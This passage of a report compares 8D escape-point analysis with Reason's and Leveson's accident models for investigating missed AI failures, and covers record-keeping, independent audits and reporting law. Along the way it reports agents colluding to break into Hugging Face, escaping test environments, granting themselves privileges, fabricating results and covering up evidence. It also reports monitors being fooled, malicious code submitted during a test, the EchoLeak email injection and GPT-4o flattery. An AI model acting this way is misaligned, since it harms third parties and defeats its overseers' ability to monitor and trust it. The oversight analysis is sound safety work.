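If the team can't show that either the fix or the control is good enough, it can still limit what the model can reach. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, alignment evaluations that could block internal use, and a period of restricted access before more employees could use it as a coding agent. It also extended its internal monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including in training runs and evaluations.

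## Is it a mistake to look for one failed control?

An 8D team looks for one escape point for each root cause. Many accident researchers think this is a mistake, because serious accidents usually have several causes and get past several defences. The best-known versions of this argument come from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT.

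### Reason's layers of defence

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examines disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Each had several causes, all necessary and none sufficient alone. Some were active failures, which are mistakes by the people operating the system. Others were latent failures, which are decisions by designers or managers that do no harm until something else triggers them. The ferry's crew left harbour with the bow doors open, but they were also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule.

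Reason also cites an analysis that found 387 root causes in 180 events at nuclear power plants, or about two per event. Operators initiated only about 8 percent of the causes. Most of the others came from maintenance or management decisions.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. An 8D team that repairs one control therefore closes one hole, and the next accident may go through others. Reason calls it "tokenism" to concentrate on preventing particular unsafe acts while leaving the conditions that produce them. He recommends changing those conditions, because new unsafe acts will keep occurring however many are prevented one by one.

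This objection only partly undermines 8D. If an accident can happen only when every control has a gap, closing any one gap would have prevented it, so it makes sense to pick one and close it properly. The objection still applies to preventing the next accident, particularly when one weakness has caused gaps in several controls, such as a blind spot they share. Reason also admits that his theory of latent failures would be of little use if people could identify those failures only after an accident.

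### Accidents in which nothing failed

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classifies Reason's model as a chain of events. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, Leveson (2004) argues that any such chain leaves out accidents in which every part works as specified.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. As programmed, the computer kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

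An 8D team could still find an escape point here, because Ford's definition covers places where a check was missing. The team might choose the review of the programmers' instructions. But it would first have to recognise that the specification was wrong, and an investigator who compares each part with its specification would find nothing wrong. OpenAI's long-running model posed a similar problem, because controls that judged single actions could work as designed while the whole sequence went wrong.

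Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as "no aircraft may take off from the wrong runway". People, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers that enforce the constraints, and they need feedback to do so. An accident means the whole structure failed to enforce a constraint. The structure can also weaken gradually. Before the 1984 leak at Bhopal, the plant's owners had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff. Leveson argues that if a worker had not left out a safety disk that day, something else would have triggered a disaster.

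CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for investigating accidents this way. *MIT OpenCourseWare's Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course slides, lists what investigators record for each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances in which it acted. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error*, similarly tells investigators to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

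The slides work through the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off from a runway that was too short. The pilots believed they were on the right one. Their airport chart did not show the changed taxi route, and the airport had faxed Comair a local notice that Comair did not give them. The tower controller was tired and doing two jobs alone. The airport had passed its last three inspections, and its managers believed that complying with the rules was enough. The analysis, by a Comair pilot, covers ten people or organisations, whereas an investigator who examined only the crew's actions would have called the crash pilot error.

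### Where to stop asking why

Leveson also objects to the term "root cause". Any cause has earlier causes, so calling one of them the root only shows where the investigator stopped. The investigator also chooses how to link the events in the chain. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted the Rozo radio beacon typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson lists seven explanations of that step. For example, the crew skipped a check, the chart and the computer used different names for the beacon, and no international standard required the names to match. Each explanation fits the events but leads to a different repair.

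The five whys make the choice look more objective than it is. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the technique only for a "very superficial review" of a simple problem and advises against using it as a main technique for incidents in complex systems. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) makes a similar criticism of its use in software operations.

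Two teams asking a chain of whys about Ford's valves could reach different answers. One could trace the hot grinding to Eaton's job instructions, and the other could trace the heat-sensitive alloy to Ford's wish to save money. Both answers fit the record, but the first team would blame the supplier and the second the customer. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists the use of investigations to serve other agendas as one of the technique's weaknesses in health care.

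8D requires a team to verify a root cause by showing that the problem comes and goes with it. This test excludes false causes, but it can't single out one cause when an accident needs several at once, because removing any of them prevents the accident. Cooler grinding and a more tolerant alloy would both pass the test. The team then has to choose on other grounds, such as which cause it can change soonest, and should say so in the report.

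### Judging a control when the outcome is known

Hindsight affects the other half of the method, the claim that a control should have caught the defect. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Each account had four possible outcomes. One group was not told what had happened, and each of four other groups was told that a different outcome was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

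Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons. In every comparison, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

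Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to students. One sentence mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. In the same way, a tester's remark that a model "felt" slightly off could seem more important once users have complained.

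Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the bias both when comparing different people and when the same people made repeated judgements. *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that psychologists regard the effect as robust, and cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it. The bias is therefore well supported, though the size of the effect in Fischhoff's original experiment is less certain.

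A related bias is to blame people more when the outcome is worse. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three invented hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation. The researchers changed only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. When there was little or no harm, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 on a five-point scale and chose punitive recommendations 42 times. When the patient died, those figures rose to 3.25 and 67. Safety experts were also affected, but less so.

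Ratings of how avoidable the incident was, the closest measure to "should have caught it", stayed at about 4 whatever happened to the patient. This is only partly reassuring, because everyone in the study knew something had gone wrong. Stating each control's scope and detection power in advance, as proposed earlier, is a stronger safeguard.

### One release, investigated twice

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that books appointments for medical clinics. After an update, the assistant tells 1 patient in 50 that an appointment is booked when it isn't.

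An 8D team traces the false confirmations to the fine-tuning data. Staff had deleted the booking commands from the example conversations because the commands contained patients' names, so the model learned to confirm appointments without making them. When the team restores the commands with the names replaced and retrains the model, it stops giving false confirmations.

The team then follows the process downstream. The data review was meant to find private information, so this fault was outside its scope. The release test was meant to check that bookings were correct. It used 500 conversations, enough that it was very unlikely to miss the fault by chance at this rate, but its model grader had access only to the assistant's words and not to the calendar. The release test is therefore the escape point. The team connects it to a test calendar and confirms that it blocks the faulty version and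 passes a sound one.

A CAST team starts with the constraint that the assistant must never confirm an appointment that isn't in the calendar. It interviews everyone who could have enforced it:

| Who | What they did | Why it made sense to them |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Deleted the booking commands | A privacy rule required them to remove names, and deletion was quickest |
| Test team | Graded only the text | They had no test calendar, and believed a nightly comparison with the real one would catch missing bookings |
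| Operations team | Switched off the nightly comparison | Most of its alarms were false, and they believed the release test checked bookings |
| Hands-on tester | Noted one missing appointment as a comment | It happened once, and the form had no way to request a delay |
| Release manager | Launched on time | The scores were good, and a delay would have lost a contract |

The CAST team finds that the test team and the operations team each relied on the other to check the bookings, so nobody did. The 8D team had no particular reason to look for this, because it stopped at the escape point and the nightly comparison came later. After the 8D repair, the two teams could still make the same mistake about cancellations.

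However, the table doesn't show which repair to make first, or whether any of them would work. A recommendation to "clarify responsibilities" is hard to test on a saved version of the model. CAST also doesn't require the team to retrain the model or calculate the test's chance of catching the fault. A careful CAST team could do both, but an 8D team has to verify its cause and its repair.

In the MIT thesis *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, a hospital safety team trained in an adapted version of CAST identified unsafe decisions by managers and the reasons for them, and learned more than with the conventional method. The trial involved only one team and one incident, and it doesn't show that patients became safer.

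### The defence of 8D

8D already addresses some of these criticisms. Reason wrote that the important question after an accident is "how and why the defences failed", and the search for an escape point is a version of that question. It shifts attention from the person who made the fault to the system that let it through. The method also doesn't require a single explanation, as Eaton's two 8Ds on the same complaint show.

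The method also produces a repair that the team can check. A company with twenty recommendations may complete the easy ones and call the investigation a success. That is harder to do with a repair at the escape point, because the team can replay the incident to see whether the control now catches it.

D7 then requires wider changes to policies and procedures. In the clinic example, the team could use D7 to look for other tests in which the grader sees only text. But D7 depends on what the team has already learned. If nobody has discovered that two teams relied on each other, nobody will know to change that. For a serious failure, it would be sensible to add a CAST analysis to Ford's method, after repairing the escape point and before D7.

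A CAST team also has to choose where to stop, though it stops further from the accident than an 8D team does. The Comair analysis goes as far as the Federal Aviation Administration, but an investigator could continue to the legislators who set its budget.

### Looking for hazards before an accident

Leveson's companion method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies the same ideas before anything goes wrong. A team draws the controllers, their actions and their feedback, then asks how each action could become unsafe.

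In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety case for AI control, the practice of limiting what a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommends STPA as a complement to model evaluations and emergency procedures. He analysed only one scenario, on paper, so the work supports the claim that STPA widens the search for causes, but not that it prevents incidents.

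*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This would suit several cases in this report. For example, controls that had suited earlier models were no longer adequate for OpenAI's long-running model. An escape-point search would lead to the test that missed this, while the constraint also raises the question of who has to check the old controls whenever a more capable model arrives. But it gives no way to measure whether safeguards "match" a capability, so a developer would still need tests with stated detection power.

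### Warnings that did not stop anything

Sometimes a control raises a warning and people carry on, as OpenAI did despite its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that the company's shorter summary used "should have" instead of "could have". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that staff reviewed one alert in June and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

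"Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" implies that somebody had good enough reason to act. To decide which applies, an investigator needs to know what the alert looked like at the time and how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

The right repair depends on why the warning had no effect. If it was vague, or looked like hundreds of false alarms, the company needs a better test. If it was clear but staff hadn't agreed when to stop, the company needs a decision rule, such as pausing any run confirmed to have breached its limits until someone outside the project has reviewed it. If people ignored such a rule, or the warning never reached anyone with the authority to act, the organisation needs to change.

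The Challenger disaster is an example of organisational failure. Before the shuttle's last launch in 1986, NASA had data on damaged seals from earlier flights, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in cold weather. Leveson says the reviews meant to resolve such concerns before each flight were flawed. A more sensitive test of the seals would have given the same reviews another warning.

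Reason (1990) explains why organisations tend to discount warnings. Production work brings quick and fairly certain results, whereas safety work brings mostly bad news, and success means that nothing happens. Managers may also filter out the bad news or blame it on careless staff. A company that delays a launch sees the losses at once but may never learn whether the delay prevented anything. Setting a decision rule in advance helps, provided that the people under pressure to launch cannot waive it by themselves.

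A company could use Fischhoff's design to find out which repair it needs. It would collect, say, 40 past warnings, including two that came before incidents, and remove everything learned afterwards. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes would decide which warnings justified a pause. If they chose both of the warnings that came before incidents and only a few others, the warnings were clear enough, and the company should look at its rules and at who applied them. If they caught both only by choosing 25 of the 40, the tests need to produce clearer evidence. Two incidents would give only a rough answer, and the company would have to leave out well-known incidents because the reviewers would already know how they ended.

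## Who investigates a missed behaviour, and what records do they need?

The company that trained a model usually investigates its failures, because it has the records. To find the escape point, the company needs records it saved before it knew anything was wrong. Others can check its finding only if the company lets them see enough of those records.

### What has to be kept

An investigation may start long after the control failed. Ford was still answering NHTSA's questions about the valves more than two years after Eaton had ground them. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November 2025 but did not trace them to a reward signal until after GPT-5.4. To find an escape point that late, a developer needs at least these records:

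| Record | What an investigator can do with it | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from every training stage | Find when the behaviour first appeared | A retrained model may start misbehaving at a different point, or not at all |
| Each version of the training data, reward signals and system prompts, with the source of any data that a model wrote | List what changed at that stage, and test a suspected cause by removing it | The cause remains a guess |
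| Each evaluation as the team ran it, with prompts, settings, grader version, threshold and individual answers | Work out what the test could have detected, and run it again | Nobody can tell bad luck from a bad test |
| Transcripts of what the model did, including its reasoning and tool calls | Build a test from the incident, and search for earlier cases | Investigators have only the complaints |
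| The release decision, with the warnings raised, who saw them and why the launch went ahead | Tell a warning that nobody raised from one that somebody overruled | People reconstruct their reasons after learning the outcome |

Investigators need evaluation records that are more detailed than the scores companies publish. An average score doesn't show whether the grader passed a bad answer or the model never gave one during the test. Investigators can find out by reading the model's answers, if the team saved them. They also need the grader's original verdicts, because the grader may have been a commercial model that its owner has since withdrawn.

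The record of the release decision is the shortest and probably the easiest to lose. OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o and the accounts employees gave the New York Times differ on whether testers had identified the flattery before launch. A dated note of what the testers reported, and to whom, would have settled that.

A large developer can afford to store checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so a hundred copies would take up 200 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $4,000 a month. Resuming training from a checkpoint requires extra data that can be several times larger than the weights, but a replay needs only the weights.

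Transcripts are harder to keep because they contain users' private information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if the company detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers have nothing stored. The paper recommends a default period that a company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for agents that could do more damage, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

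Extending the retention period helps only if somebody notices the problem before the default period ends. For behaviour that takes longer to discover, a developer could also keep a random sample of conversations from each model version, with users' permission and identifying details removed. OpenAI's deployment simulation already relies on a collection of this kind.

An AI agent may also be able to interfere with the records. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence. One of its researchers, playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, had disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so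 current models would find it very hard to do the same. It is still sensible to store logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

### Matching records to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating incidents that involve AI agents. It borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and links each type of cause to the records that could confirm it:

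| Factors | What they cover | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools and users) | The reward changes behind GPT-4o's flattery | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | A web page with hidden instructions | User prompts, outside material the agent read, tool versions and errors |
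| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans to write it again | Reasoning traces, answers and actions |

Reasoning traces and actions can help with all three rows. The factors form a chain in which problems with the system or context lead to a cognitive error, which leads directly to the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe what an agent visibly gets wrong, without assuming that it thinks as people do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

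Ezell and colleagues try out the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the scaffolding had not blocked the instructions or the leak, but not whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. To find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

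The framework is mainly for finding causes. It lists a filter that missed something as a system factor, alongside faulty training data, and has no separate step for identifying which control should have caught the problem first. An 8D team could add that step. For EchoLeak, the team would start with the check on incoming email and then move to the check on outgoing data. The framework already calls for developers to keep records of their evaluation methods, results and safety measures, but not their reasons for a release, so most of the necessary records would be available.

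Outsiders without such records often can't identify which control missed a behaviour. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. The research laboratory Transluce investigates what agents do on the public internet. An October 2026 entry in its *Incident Investigations* describes a possible new pattern of searches in historical newspaper archives. The entry lists the model and its operator as unknown, so investigators don't know whose controls to check.

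### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

METR already had 44 incidents on file from its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, including agents that broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges or made up results. The incidents came from published system cards, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rates each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and for deceptiveness, meaning what it did to avoid detection. The incidents show that such behaviour is not confined to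 one company, but they can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or unreported. The two ratings would help investigators choose cases, but neither assesses the controls that let the behaviour through.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers the misbehaviour itself, including which models took part, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers its origin, such as whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had rewarded it and whether it emerged suddenly.

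To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with model-based classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred during training;
- ideally, retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour changes.

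This would provide nearly everything a replay needs. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

Most of the questions are about causes. In The Decoder's account, only two deal with safeguards: which ones were active during the incident, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Answering both would not identify the escape point, because a list of active safeguards leaves out any that should have existed but didn't. Most of the escape points in OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were tests that were missing or too narrow. An investigator would also have to ask where the behaviour could first have been detected and what was in place there.

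Searching the training data could also help answer that question. If agents had often behaved in a similar way during training, someone reading a sample of the training transcripts could have found the problem before anyone tested the finished model. The escape point might then be the monitoring of the training run.

### What METR could investigate at OpenAI

METR tried a narrower investigation after the Hugging Face incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR, and METR's Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they agreed in advance to answer seven questions, took no payment and gave OpenAI the right to redact their findings. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

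METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers, which OpenAI never ran. The investigators could not have explained the agents' motives in this detail without the transcripts.

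The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded much of what an 8D team would examine. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* lists earlier episodes during training and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs among the exclusions. So METR could not trace the behaviour back to its origin in training or assess whether OpenAI had repaired the right controls. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. To find the escape point, an 8D team would ask why OpenAI's monitoring took so long, but that question was left to OpenAI's own investigation.

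In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test run by the UK's AISI. AISI responded in two ways that closely match the separate "escape" and "occur" paths in an 8D. It improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In October, AISI (2026) published a separate investigation of why the model had attempted the attack. However, AISI was not independent, because it was investigating controls it had built.

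### What outside reviewers now get

External evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In 8D terms, these evaluators worked at a late control point and could not see the control points closer to the cause.

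In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the conclusions.

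The redactions can still be extensive. METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and conducted about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

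METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and on 20 October it published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Two days later it reported on a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A test like this is better evidence about a monitor than a record with no alarms, because it shows what the monitor can miss.

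OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The three other assessors have tasks that bear more directly on missed controls:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Records it can use |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
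| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |

METR's task is the closest to a search for escape points, because METR starts with a training run and looks for what the controls missed. Transluce's task is more like checking a factory's gauges before anyone has found a bad part.

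The conditions limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of the reasoning at a release gate may never be written down, so this rule could make overruled warnings hard to report.

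Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a fault that attackers could exploit, but the company should save the faulty version and the old control before making the repair. Otherwise, nobody could confirm that the repair catches what the old control missed.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Early in December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. If Apollo is right, the restriction would seriously hinder the search for an escape point, because the cause and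 the control that missed it may belong to different stages of training, and an assessor who sees only one stage can't tell which control was nearest the cause.

### What the law makes a company report

These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies set most of the terms. A legal duty to report incidents could do more if it covered the failed safeguard as well as the event.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code sets out what a report should contain. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues discuss, asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The final text, from July 2025, keeps both and explicitly includes any failure or circumvention of the measures meant to reduce the risk, so a company that follows the code has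 to say which safeguard failed, if one did.

If a company had no control for a behaviour, as OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, it could truthfully say that none of its safeguards had failed. A regulator would learn more by also asking where the company could have detected the problem.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A company must report the date, the reasons the event counts as a "critical safety incident", a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give a cause or name the safeguard that failed. It normally has 15 days to report and may amend the report later. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have required the date, the reasons and a short description within 72 hours. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

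Deadlines this short suit a first warning, since a proper investigation could take months. But the California model doesn't require a second report once the company knows more. It also defines incidents narrowly, mostly as those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery, the goblins and the decline in Claude Code would probably not have qualified.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Unlike a reporting duty, an audit could show before any incident whether a company keeps its checkpoints, evaluation results and records of its release decisions. Its usefulness will depend on whether auditors consider checking those records part of their job.

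In the valve case, NHTSA could demand information from Ford, and it published Ford's answers, which included Eaton's 8D forms. The European Commission has the closest equivalent power for AI, since it can request documents from the developers of general-purpose models. But NHTSA obtained the 8D forms because Eaton had already filled them in, as suppliers in the car industry routinely do. AI developers have no standard form for recording why a defect escaped, so a regulator would have to ask them and specify which records should support the answer.
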